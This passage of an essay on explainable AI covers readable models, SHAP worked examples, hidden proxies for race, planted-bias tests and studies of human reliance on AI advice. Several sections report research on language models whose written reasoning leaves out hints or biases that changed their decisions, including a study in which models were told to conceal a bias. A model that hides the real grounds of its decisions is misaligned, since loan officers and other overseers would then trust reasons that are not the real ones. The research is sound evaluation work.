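Here *p* is the probability that the patient dies and *b* is a constant. Each *f* is a curve that the training program fits to the records. A doctor can look at the curve for age, for instance, and see how the risk changes as patients get older. The model also included terms for some pairs of inputs, which doctors could view as coloured maps.

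Suppose the contributions for a patient without asthma add up to −2, which corresponds to a probability of about 12 per cent. If asthma contributes −0.5, the total for an otherwise identical patient with asthma is −2.5, and the probability falls to about 8 per cent. A doctor who sees the −0.5 can tell that something is wrong. The developers can set it to zero or replace it with a positive number without changing the rest of the model.

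Caruana and colleagues' model had indeed learned that asthma lowers the risk. It also predicted at least as well as a random forest, a less readable model that combines many decision trees. The researchers measured how often each model assigned a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their model scored 0.86 and the random forest 0.85.

The doctors could judge and reject the model's asthma term even though they could not have written the model themselves, which is Buijsman's objection to the Catch-22 argument in a medical setting. However, they noticed the mistake because it contradicted something every doctor knows. A false pattern in a less familiar blood test might have looked plausible. The model also had no record of why asthma patients survived more often, so the doctors had to supply the reason from their knowledge of hospitals.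 MYCIN similarly had no record of why young children should not take tetracycline.

### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should use readable models for all high-stakes decisions if they can.

Rudin first argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to an opaque model. If it gave the same answer as the model in every case, people could decide with the explanation and discard the model. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong about some cases, and the user may not know which ones. This resembles the Catch-22 objection, because in both arguments a good enough explanation makes the opaque model unnecessary. But Rudin would replace the opaque model with another learned model, and Robbins with hand-written rules.

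The argument is strongest against explanations that imitate a whole model. A narrower explanation can still be correct, such as an explanation of how much lower one applicant's debt would have had to be for the loan to be approved.

She also denies that people usually have to give up accuracy for readability when the inputs are meaningful facts such as age or income. One of her examples concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to estimate the risk that an offender will commit another crime. Its formula is a trade secret. Rudin and her colleagues used records from Florida to train a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It consists of three rules, which a judge applies in order:

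1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest. In all remaining cases, predict no arrest.

According to Rudin, this list was about as accurate as COMPAS. It may still be unacceptable, because the first rule counts a young man's age and sex against him even if he has no previous offence, and a judge may think that neither should affect his sentence. But she can raise that objection as soon as she reads the list. Whether to prefer these rules to a less accurate set without age and sex is a moral question, and she can't settle it from the records.

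Rudin gives another reason to expect that readable models exist. For many data sets, many different models predict almost equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple. This is a reason to look for a readable model before using an opaque one, but it does not guarantee finding one.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

In a footnote to his 2019 paper, Robbins refers to "widespread acknowledgement" that explainability and power conflict. Later research does not support such a general claim. Buijsman noted in 2026 that several studies had looked for a clear trade-off between explainability and accuracy and failed to find one.

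Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) found further evidence for this in a large comparison, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*. They tested seven kinds of additive model, similar to the one for pneumonia, against seven other common methods. They used twenty datasets arranged in tables, like a bank's records, and trained models 68,500 times with different settings. They concluded that data of this kind involves no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability.

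Opaque methods have also improved. *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) presented TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN predicted better than the established methods it was compared with, including those that usually do best. A readable model that matches the older opaque methods may therefore be less accurate than the newest ones.

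"Readable" models also vary widely in how easy they are to understand. A judge can learn three rules by heart. An additive model with fifty curves and a number of paired terms takes much longer to check, and a decision tree with a thousand branches may be no easier to understand than a neural network. Even if a comparison that counts all of these as readable finds no loss of accuracy, a model that the bank's loan officers would understand might still be less accurate.

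For a lender, the evidence supports trying a readable model first and measuring how much better an opaque one performs. If the opaque model is slightly better, the lender has to decide whether the gain is worth more than being able to inspect every decision. These results do not extend to photographs, brain scans or recorded speech. An additive model of a brain scan, for example, would give each pixel its own curve, but a single pixel cannot show whether there is a tumour.

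### Letting a machine draft the rules

Robbins himself describes a role for machine learning in writing rules. He imagines a diagnostic model that counts a particular eye colour as evidence for a disease. Doctors would not know whether this was a good reason, so the explanation could not justify a diagnosis. But they could investigate, and if they found that the eye colour indicated the disease, programmers could add it to a hand-coded program. In 2025 Robbins called an explanation used this way a "hypothesis generator".

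The soybean program went further and drafted complete rules. Language models, which are trained on large amounts of text, can now do this without records of past cases. In *"Oh LLM, I'm Asking Thee, Please Give Me a Decision Tree"*, Knauer, Koddenbrock and colleagues (2025) prompted such models to write decision trees from what the models had learned in training. On some small datasets, these trees predicted better than trees fitted to the data. The method could help a small lender with too few past loans to learn from.

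The lender's staff would then read the draft, strike out rules based on unacceptable considerations and test the rest. This division of work suits people's abilities. They may be unable to say how much debt is too much, but they can assess a proposed limit by checking how it would have affected past applicants.

A rule can still be wrong after a person approves it. The doctors caught the asthma rule because it surprised them, but a language model trained on medical and financial texts is likely to write rules that sound sensible. It can also give a reason for each rule, which MYCIN's developers failed to do. That could help a reviewer, but a convincing reason for a bad rule would make the rule harder to catch. The lender would therefore need to check the rules against actual cases as well as read them. Knauer and colleagues measured how well the trees predicted, but not how well people could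 review them.

### A learned tree and a hand-written one

Robbins (2025) accepts that some learned models need no separate explanation. He calls decision trees "intrinsically explainable" and gives a simple one for loans. It approves applicants who earn more than 5,000 euros a month, or who earn more than 3,000 and have no debt, and rejects everyone else. He admits that this is a poor rule, since it would refuse a loan to someone who earns 4,900 euros and owes 10 but grant one to someone who earns 5,100 and owes a million.

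A loan officer can find these faults by reading the tree, whether a programmer wrote it or a training program derived it from past loans. The code could be identical in both cases, but the figures of 5,000 and 3,000 would have different origins. A programmer might have chosen them because they seemed reasonable, while a training program would have selected them because they best separated the borrowers who repaid from those who did not. The officer would have to look outside the tree to find out where the figures came from.

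If the hand-written tree is explainable, the learned one must be too, so the Catch-22 objection gives the bank no reason to avoid machine learning as such. Robbins's advice in 2019 ruled out the learned tree, but his less strict advice in 2025, to avoid black-box models whenever interpretability is a requirement, allows it.

The newer advice suits a lender, which can expect a readable model to predict fairly well. It is harder to follow for a hospital that wants help with brain scans, since a short decision tree cannot read an image. If its doctors need to know what a diagnosis was based on, they can read the scan themselves, or use an opaque model and trust a post-hoc explanation of its output.

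## Whether explanations show that a model used biased considerations

A hospital or bank that keeps an opaque model has to rely on post-hoc explanations to find out what a decision was based on. The Catch-22 argument assumes that these explanations are accurate. In practice, a loan officer who suspects that a refusal depended on race may get a list of inputs with a number next to each. She has to know how the software calculated those numbers to tell what they rule out.

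### How SHAP divides a score among the inputs

One of the most popular methods is SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations", which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017. It uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among members who contributed unequally. In SHAP, the members are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between an applicant's score and the average score.

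Suppose a loan model uses only income and postcode. SHAP needs to know what the score would be if the model had only some of this information. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other applicants, runs the model many times and takes the average. For one refused applicant, the results are:

| Known inputs | Average score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 50 |
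| Income only | 60 |
| Postcode only | 30 |
| Both | 36 |

Her score of 36 is 14 points below the average of 50. SHAP divides this difference as follows:

1. If income comes first, it raises the score from 50 to 60, a change of +10. Postcode then lowers it from 60 to 36, a change of −24.
2. If postcode comes first, it lowers the score from 50 to 30, a change of −20. Income then raises it from 30 to 36, a change of +6.
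3. The contribution of each input is its average change over the two orders. Income contributes (10 + 6) / 2 = +8, and postcode contributes (−24 − 20) / 2 = −22.

The two contributions add up to −14, as they should. For any number of inputs, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the contribution of input i, n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the average score when only the inputs in the set S are known. The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i, which is always one half when there are two inputs. The second bracket is the change in the average score when i is added to S. With twenty inputs there are more than a million sets to evaluate, so the software usually evaluates a sample of them or uses a shortcut.

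Shapley proved that no other division meets a short list of reasonable conditions. One is that the contributions add up to the total, and another is that an input which never makes a difference gets zero. But the result still depends on how the software fills in missing values. Take a model that ignores income and scores applicants by district alone, giving 30 points in district A and 70 in district B. Half of all applicants live in each district, but 80 per cent of those with low incomes live in A. For a low-income applicant from A, there are two possible explanations:

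- If the software fills in the districts of random applicants, the average score with only her income known is 50. Income contributes 0 and district −20.
- If it fills in the districts of applicants with similar incomes, that average is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 70 = 38. Income contributes −6 and district −14.

Both versions are in use. A loan officer who sees the second could easily conclude that the model penalises low incomes, which it does not.

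### What a contribution of −22 leaves open

In the first example, the postcode lowered the applicant's score by 22 points, but the officer still does not know why it did. Perhaps most people in the area are black and the model has learned from records that reflect past discrimination, in which case the postcode is a proxy for race. Or perhaps house prices there are falling, so the bank would recover less if it had to sell the house. SHAP would give −22 either way, because it is calculated from the model's scores alone, without data on race or house prices. The bank would need other data to distinguish the two possibilities. For instance, it could check whether the postcode still predicts repayment once house prices are added to the model.

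A proxy can also be spread over several inputs. Robbins points out that a bank would probably not give its model the applicant's race, but that the model could learn to use her name, her address or some combination of inputs that nobody would suspect. An invented example shows how this can escape SHAP. A bank has 400 applicants, and its model scores them by district and by whether they rent or own their home:

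| | Renters | Owners |
|---|---|---|
| North | 90 black, 10 white: score 30 | 10 black, 90 white: score 70 |
| South | 10 black, 90 white: score 70 | 90 black, 10 white: score 30 |

Half of the applicants in the north are black, and so are half of the renters. An applicant's district and whether she rents therefore carry no information about race separately, but together they identify it correctly for 90 per cent of applicants. Suppose a renter in the north scores 30. The average score is 50 if only her district is known, and the same if only her renting is known, so SHAP gives −10 to each. If the loan officer checks whether either input is a proxy for race, she finds equal numbers of black and white applicants for each and may well accept the refusal. Yet black applicants score 34 on average and white applicants 66, which the bank would discover by comparing the two groups.

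### Whether anyone can check an explanation

Robbins's more basic objection is that people cannot tell whether an explanation is accurate, just as they could not check a translation from a language that nobody reads. He also compares explanation software to an outside committee trying to work out what a hiring committee considered. The outside committee sees the applications and knows who got the job, but never speaks to the people who decided. Robbins concludes that such software only adds one opaque process to another.

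Durán and Jongsma similarly argue that each explanation tool needs a further tool to check it, and Buijsman's reply helps with both arguments. He separates the worry that a tool might be opaque from the worry that even a clear tool might describe the model wrongly. He thinks opaque tools are uncommon because explanation tools often involve no machine learning. Robbins calls SHAP a machine learning model, but its central formula is public and anyone can work through a small case by hand. Buijsman takes the second worry seriously for methods that replace the model with a simpler one, such as a weighted sum, but he thinks measures of each input's importance are correct, though limited.

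The bank can test this in the postcode example by keeping the applicant's income, swapping in other people's postcodes and checking whether the average score rises from 36 to 60. It doesn't need to understand the patterns inside the model to do this. Robbins's outside committee would also learn much more if it could resubmit the same application a thousand times, with one line changed, to a hiring committee that had forgotten the earlier versions.

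However, such a test shows only that the postcode matters, not what it stands for. Buijsman concedes the same about images. A heat map may highlight a shovel in a photograph, but the model might have responded to its colour, shape or something more complicated.

Zerilli argues in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that an explanation can often justify a decision without describing a model's inner workings. Judges explain their sentences by what they believed and wanted to achieve, and nobody asks what happened in their brains. He thinks a similar account of a model may be enough if it tracks how the model behaves. The bank can test an explanation against this standard by checking whether it lets an officer predict how a different postcode would change the score. But the officer could also predict that moving the northern renter to the south would raise the renter's score, and still not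 know that race was involved.

### Tests with a planted bias

Researchers test explanation methods by training a model to rely on a consideration they have chosen, then checking whether the explanations reveal it. Someone who cannot read a language can test a translator in a similar way, by using sentences whose meaning she already knows.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with a model that estimates children's stage of development from hand X-rays. They pasted a hospital's tag onto the training images of all children who had not reached puberty, so the model learned to use the tag. To check that it had, they added the tag to images that the model had placed in other age groups, and counted a model as relying on the tag only if more than 85 per cent of these images then moved to the pre-puberty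 group. With normal models, trained for comparison, fewer than 10 per cent moved. Other models learned to rely on a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

Adebayo and colleagues then compared heat maps from four methods with an ideal map that marked only the tag. On their scale, 1 means two images are identical, and scores between 0.5 and 0.7 indicate moderate similarity. The maps for the model that relied on the tag scored between 0.65 and 0.81, so they showed the planted bias. But when the normal model processed images with a tag, its maps scored between 0.46 and 0.61, even though it did not use the tag. A doctor who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have had only weak evidence that the model relied on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

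These results count against Buijsman's claim, at least for heat maps. A map may correctly record some calculation on the model, but the conclusion a doctor would naturally draw from it can be false.

The doctor also has to know what to look for. In another test, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, rated whether they would recommend a program that identifies dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). When the program relied on a planted signal and nobody had warned them, their median rating was 3 with each of three kinds of explanation and 4 without any. The explanations may have made them more hesitant, but not enough to reject the program. Among participants who had been warned, only one group rejected it, with a median of 2. That group's explanations came from a method that measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names in advance.

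*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score explanation methods on this task and concludes, more favourably, that some of them may detect a planted signal even if the user does not know about it. Both studies concern planted signals in general, and a signal such as a blurred background cannot occur in a loan application. But a proxy that combines district and renting presents the same difficulty, because an officer has to suspect it before she can look for it. Developers can also make explanations misleading on purpose.

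In a more recent planted-bias test, described in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to favour or disfavour applicants with a certain attribute. In half of the 80 cases, they told it to keep this out of its written reasoning, and in the other half to state it openly. Their software generated pairs of applications that differed in that attribute and compared the decisions. It found 34 of the 40 secret biases, got the direction right every time, and correctly classified all 40 open ones as openly stated. In the six cases it missed, it had wrongly classified ordinary financial reasoning as a mention of the attribute.

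### The stated reasons of language models

Banks and employers can also ask a language model to assess an application and give its reasons. Many such models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and a loan officer can read it without knowing Shapley's formula. But this text is also an output of the model, and it may leave out something that affected the decision.

Researchers can test this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. They first record the model's answer without a hint, say B. Then they ask again with a remark that favours C, for example that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model now chooses C, the hint has probably changed its answer, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint in 2025 to test two models trained to reason at length. When a hint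 changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so an officer should not take length as a sign of honesty.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are publicly available. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 of them. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of these cases. A model's developer and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. When the hint was a suggestion from the user, the average rate was 53.9 per cent.

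The best models in Young's study therefore did much better than the two that Chen and colleagues tested, but the measurement is uncertain because it depends on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young found that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the models' preliminary reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers, so an officer who saw only the final answer would miss most of these admissions.

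A hint in an exam question is also very different from an applicant's race. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied a case closer to the loan officer's. They gave language models real résumés from people in information technology and asked whether to interview each candidate, changing the names to suggest a different race or gender but leaving the qualifications unchanged. All the prompts warned against discrimination. With simple prompts the models treated the groups almost equally, but when they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent. The differences favoured black candidates over white ones and women over men.

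The models' written reasons did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks looked most closely at Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it invited black and female candidates 10 to 11 per cent more often. Changing the name or gender reversed the decision for 63 résumés. Neither race nor gender appeared as a factor in the model's reasoning for any of them.

Having to write out reasons can also change a model's decisions. In one setting, three leading models showed racial differences of 6 to 9 per cent when they answered only yes or no. The differences disappeared when the models had to reason first, but returned when the prompt asked for only the top 10 per cent of candidates.

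Karvonen and Marks also investigated what a proxy stands for. They removed the names from the résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. Candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically black institutions, did better than those from Georgetown and Emory. The colleges might have signalled prestige or something else besides race, so the researchers used a separate set of texts to measure how the numbers passed between the model's layers differed for black and white people. They then shifted these numbers to the midpoint between the two groups while the model assessed the résumés. This greatly reduced the preference for Howard and Morehouse, which suggests that the model had treated them as signs of race.

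SHAP can't provide that evidence about a postcode, because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs. The method that can provide it requires access to the model's internals, which a bank that rents its model from another company usually won't have.

### Opposite decisions with the same reason

Arcuschin and colleagues searched for unstated biases more widely, in hiring, university admissions and loans. A language model read a small sample of applications and suggested attributes that might affect a decision. Other software then produced two versions of each application, one with the attribute and one without, and seven language models decided on both. The researchers counted an attribute as an unstated bias if it passed two tests:

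- It changed decisions in one direction more often than in the other, by more than chance would explain.
- The models cited it as a reason in at most 30 per cent of their responses in the pairs where the decision changed.

For loans, five of the seven models showed such a bias in favour of women. Three models favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English, and two favoured formally written applications. The effects were mostly between 2 and 5 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often than otherwise similar applicants, and mentioned religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision changed.

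In one of these pairs, the applications differed by a single sentence about the applicant's religion. When the model refused the loan, it described the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, but when it approved the loan, it concluded that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. A loan officer who read either response alone would find an acceptable reason and let the decision stand. She could notice the effect of religion only by comparing the two responses, which she can't do when she has only one application.

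An officer might also make the opposite mistake, taking a mention of race as evidence of bias and overturning a decision that did not depend on race. One of the seven models, Grok 4.1 Fast, often mentioned race or gender in its reasoning, sometimes only to call them irrelevant to the loan. Arcuschin and colleagues' software tended to treat such remarks as admissions that race or gender had affected the decision.

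The method also depends on the attributes that the first language model suggests, so it may miss a proxy that nobody has thought of. It doesn't determine which attributes are unacceptable, either. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic effect on decisions and leave users to judge whether, say, a formal writing style should count. The models tested all date from early 2026 or before, and newer models' explanations may be more or less complete.

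### Errors that no consideration reveals

A model can be biased without using any biased consideration, like the mole classifier that performs poorly on dark skin. Suppose it recognises 90 of 100 malignant moles on light skin but only 60 of 100 on dark skin. For each of the 40 it misses on dark skin, a correct explanation might list a smooth edge and an even colour. A doctor would accept these as signs of a harmless mole. The classifier may miss more moles on dark skin because these signs are less reliable there, and because the training photographs included too few dark-skinned patients for it to learn the difference.

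To find the difference, the hospital has to count the missed cancers separately for each group. This means following up moles that the program labels harmless, which doctors would not normally biopsy. If the hospital follows up only the moles labeled malignant, it will not count the 40 missed cancers.

Comparing outcomes also has weaknesses. The hospital or bank needs to know which group each person belongs to, and many banks avoid recording race. A difference between groups also does not prove that the model used a bad consideration. A bank may refuse more applicants from one group because their incomes are lower, which may or may not be fair. To compare mistakes across groups, the bank must also know which decisions were mistaken, but it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

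### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The city of Amsterdam tried to build an unbiased model, called Smart Check, to select welfare applications that needed further investigation. According to an article republished by the Pulitzer Center, the city consulted experts and asked for feedback from people the system would affect. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (2025) is a journalistic analysis of the model, its documentation and its results.

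Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a readable type of model related to the one that linked asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. It calculated a risk score from 15 inputs and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the inputs concerned matters such as housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. None stated an applicant's gender or ethnic background, though the developers knew that some might act as proxies. Staff could see which data had led to a flag, and one of them had to confirm that an investigation was justified. The system therefore met most of the demands of those who support the principle of explicability.

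The city found the bias by comparing mistakes. It ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The results of the original model differed by nationality:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
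| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures, but treated Dutch applicants worse by the last, because a flag against a Dutch person was more likely to be a mistake. The city decided to equalise the second measure, reasoning that all groups should bear the burden of unjustified investigations equally. By this measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

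These measures generally cannot all be equal across groups if one group really has more applications that need investigating. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 40 of 100 in group B need investigating. In both groups, the model flags 70 per cent of those who need it and 30 per cent of those who do not. In group A it correctly flags 42 people and wrongly flags 12, so 22 per cent of its flags are mistakes. In group B it correctly flags 28 and wrongly flags 18, so 39 per cent are mistakes. Applicants who need no investigation face the same risk of being flagged in both groups, but a flag is less reliable in group B.

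To reduce the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave applications from people with a Western nationality more weight if they had needed investigation and less if they had not, and did the reverse for everyone else's. When the city tested the new model, people with Western and non-Western nationalities had almost the same share of wrongful flags. But full-time parents, who had already been more likely to be wrongly flagged, were now at a greater disadvantage.

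The city then used the model on real applications in the summer of 2023. The bias was now reversed. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations, but did not find faulty applications much more reliably than staff had. In November 2023 the city announced that it would shelve the project.

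Lighthouse Reports traces part of the failure to the training data. More than half of the past cases in that data had needed investigation, while staff had normally flagged only about 7 per cent of the people they dealt with. The threshold of 0.56 was therefore probably too low, and the city could have raised it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, even though anyone on the project could inspect how the model used its 15 inputs. The labels may also have been unreliable, since the city admitted that whether an application had deserved investigation was partly a matter of interpretation.

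By comparing outcomes, the city learned that its model was unfair, but not why, and individual applicants learned very little. A woman the model flagged in the summer of 2023 could not tell from the 22 per cent figure whether her own flag was a mistake. An explanation might have shown her that it was based on an old address or on savings she no longer had, which she could then have corrected. If the explanation had listed her nationality, staff could have changed that entry to confirm that it affected the score, and then rejected the flag at once. But nationality could have affected the score even if the explanation did not list it.

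## Whether people given explanations make better decisions

An explanation that lists nationality among the reasons for flagging an applicant protects her only if the official reads it, sees that nationality should not count and rejects the flag. To test whether people do this, researchers have asked participants to decide a series of cases with advice from an AI system that is sometimes wrong. Some participants also get explanations of the advice. Following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice is called appropriate reliance. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.

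An explanation can fail to improve a decision for different reasons. A loan officer may read that an applicant's postcode lowered the score without learning that the postcode was a proxy for race. She may get an explanation that mentions race but skim past it. Or she may notice the mention of race but let the refusal stand because she assumes the bank knows what it is doing. A more informative explanation would solve only the first problem, but researchers who record only her final decision cannot tell which problem occurred.

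### Accurate systems and worse decisions

Buijsman disputes the view that a reliable opaque system needs no explanation, arguing that a better system does not necessarily lead to better decisions. A person usually has the final say in high-risk settings, and he thinks that person will often struggle to rely on the system appropriately without an explanation.

Buijsman adds that explanations can improve decisions in the long run, because developers who know why a system failed may be able to repair it. The cause was easy to guess when Tesla's software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, but the causes of many errors are less obvious. He concedes that hoping for targeted repairs may be partly wishful thinking, since developers can often do little except retrain the model on different data.

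There is good evidence that a more accurate AI system does not guarantee better decisions. Buijsman describes a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters used an AI system to help assess 44 job candidates. Recruiters whose system was 85 per cent accurate did worse than those whose system was 75 per cent accurate. The recruiters with the more accurate system also spent less time on the task and clicked on less of the material, so they had probably stopped checking the system's output.

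Telling people how accurate a system is may not help much either. In a 2019 experiment by Yin and colleagues, participants agreed with a model 81 per cent of the time when they had read that it was 95 per cent accurate, and 75 per cent of the time when they had read that it was 60 per cent accurate.

### Telling good advice from bad

Buijsman also cites *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) as evidence that people ignore a system more accurate than they are. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, then saw the system's answer and could change their own. Without explanations, their accuracy was 55.5 per cent before they saw the advice and 53.9 per cent afterwards, although the system was right about 86 per cent of reviews in general.

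However, the researchers had selected each participant's 16 reviews so that the system was right about only half of them, and anyone who always followed it would have scored 50 per cent. The experiment shows how well people could tell the system's good advice from its bad advice, with and without explanations that highlighted the words that had most influenced it. It does not show that people lost out by ignoring a better adviser.

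| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before seeing the advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after seeing the advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Wrong at first, switched to correct advice | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Right at first, switched to wrong advice | 28.1% | 30.6% |

Participants without explanations switched to correct advice hardly more often than to wrong advice, so they could barely tell the two apart. Those with explanations accepted more of the correct advice. They also accepted slightly more of the wrong advice, but that difference could be due to chance.

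The explanations made a modest difference overall. After the advice, accuracy rose by 2.5 percentage points in the group with explanations and fell by 1.6 in the group without them, a statistically significant difference. But the group with explanations had started lower, and the two groups' final scores did not differ significantly. Schemmer and colleagues also note that people are barely better than chance at spotting fake hotel reviews, so participants had little knowledge to help them judge the highlighted words.

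The explanations reduced under-reliance but not over-reliance. This would help a bank that wants its staff to make better use of a good model, but it would not give a loan officer the control Robbins describes, because she would still let through as many refusals made for bad reasons as before.

### Why an explanation may add little

Other experiments have had similarly modest results. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a review of research on AI advice, concludes that explanations showing the importance of each input rarely lead to appropriate reliance, and that many studies found explanations made reliance less appropriate. Buijsman cites four studies from 2020 to 2023 that found little or no improvement. One of them, by Wang and Yin, is less negative than he suggests. Schemmer and colleagues count it as finding a benefit from one kind of explanation, which listed the importance of each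 input to a single output, and no effect from three other kinds.

Specialists do not necessarily benefit more from explanations. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone and 87.7 per cent with an AI system's prediction. When they also saw a map of the regions that had influenced the prediction, they were right 88.5 per cent of the time, a further gain that could easily be due to chance. Technical training may not be enough either. Robbins cites a 2024 study in which SHAP's explanations confused people with advanced knowledge of mathematics and machine learning and did not help them classify cases better.

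Some participants may hardly look at the explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that, contrary to its initial assumption, not everyone read the explanations in detail. People may also have less reason to read an explanation if they already agree with the advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which people scrutinised a system's reasoning less when they agreed with its conclusion. A loan officer who would have refused an applicant anyway might therefore never notice that the model had recommended refusal for a bad reason.

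### Explanations that make an answer easy to check

Explanations have worked better when they helped people check the answer. Buijsman cites studies in which Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) and de Jong and colleagues (2025) designed explanations for a particular task to make the system's answers easier to check. Participants over-relied on the system less and performed better overall.

Buijsman also describes a 2024 study by Spatola in which people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot. Some saw only the chatbot's answers, and others also saw explanations. Those who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more, and kept relying on it just as much when its answers got worse. Buijsman concludes that explanations can keep people alert to a system's mistakes.

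An explanation helps with a puzzle because the reader can check it. If a chatbot sets out the steps of a calculation, she can go through them and find any mistake. She can see whether the steps lead to the answer without knowing whether the chatbot really used them, so the explanation lets her verify the answer even though it may reveal nothing about how the system works.

A loan officer cannot check a refusal in this way, even with an explanation of the model. She can still object if an input is unacceptable, but the puzzle experiments did not test whether people do this, so they are weak evidence that explanations would help her.

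Written explanations have a further disadvantage when they are hard to check. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier experiments found that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking their accuracy or logic. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the system presented its advice. But participants overrode wrong advice 37.7 per cent of the time with explanations and 40.0 per cent without, so the explanations did not help them catch mistakes.

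Giving people the underlying evidence might make them more careful. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the evidence more reported relying less on the system, while those who used its explanations more reported relying on it more. The effects were small, and the causation may run the other way. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed", which suggests that distrust led people to check the evidence.

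### Clinicians with a biased model

Experiments with deliberately biased systems come closer to the situation that worries supporters of the principle of explicability. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published one of the largest of these experiments in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the university's own account by Malcom and Smith, describes the main results.

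The study involved 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, each clinician saw nine cases. A computer randomly assigned 226 clinicians to receive explanations with the AI system's predictions and 231 to receive predictions alone. The explanation was a heat map of the chest X-ray showing which areas the prediction was based on.

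Without help, the clinicians were right about 73 per cent of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with the heat maps. The researchers also trained some models to be biased, including one that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Biased models reduced the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, to about 62 per cent, and the heat maps did not help them recover.

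Some of these maps clearly marked areas that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, such as bones of low density in patients over 80. A clinician who understood such a map could have ignored the prediction and returned to her own judgement, which was right more often. But to understand it, she had to notice that it highlighted bone, work out that low bone density is a sign of old age, and conclude that the model was treating age as evidence of pneumonia.

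The clinicians may have failed to take one of these steps, or they may have noticed something odd and trusted the prediction anyway. The published accuracy figures don't show which happened. Jabbour says that clinicians have to understand what the explanation is communicating. If a lack of understanding is the problem, a sentence stating that the prediction was based on the patient's age might have worked better than a map.

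### Gender and a proxy for gender

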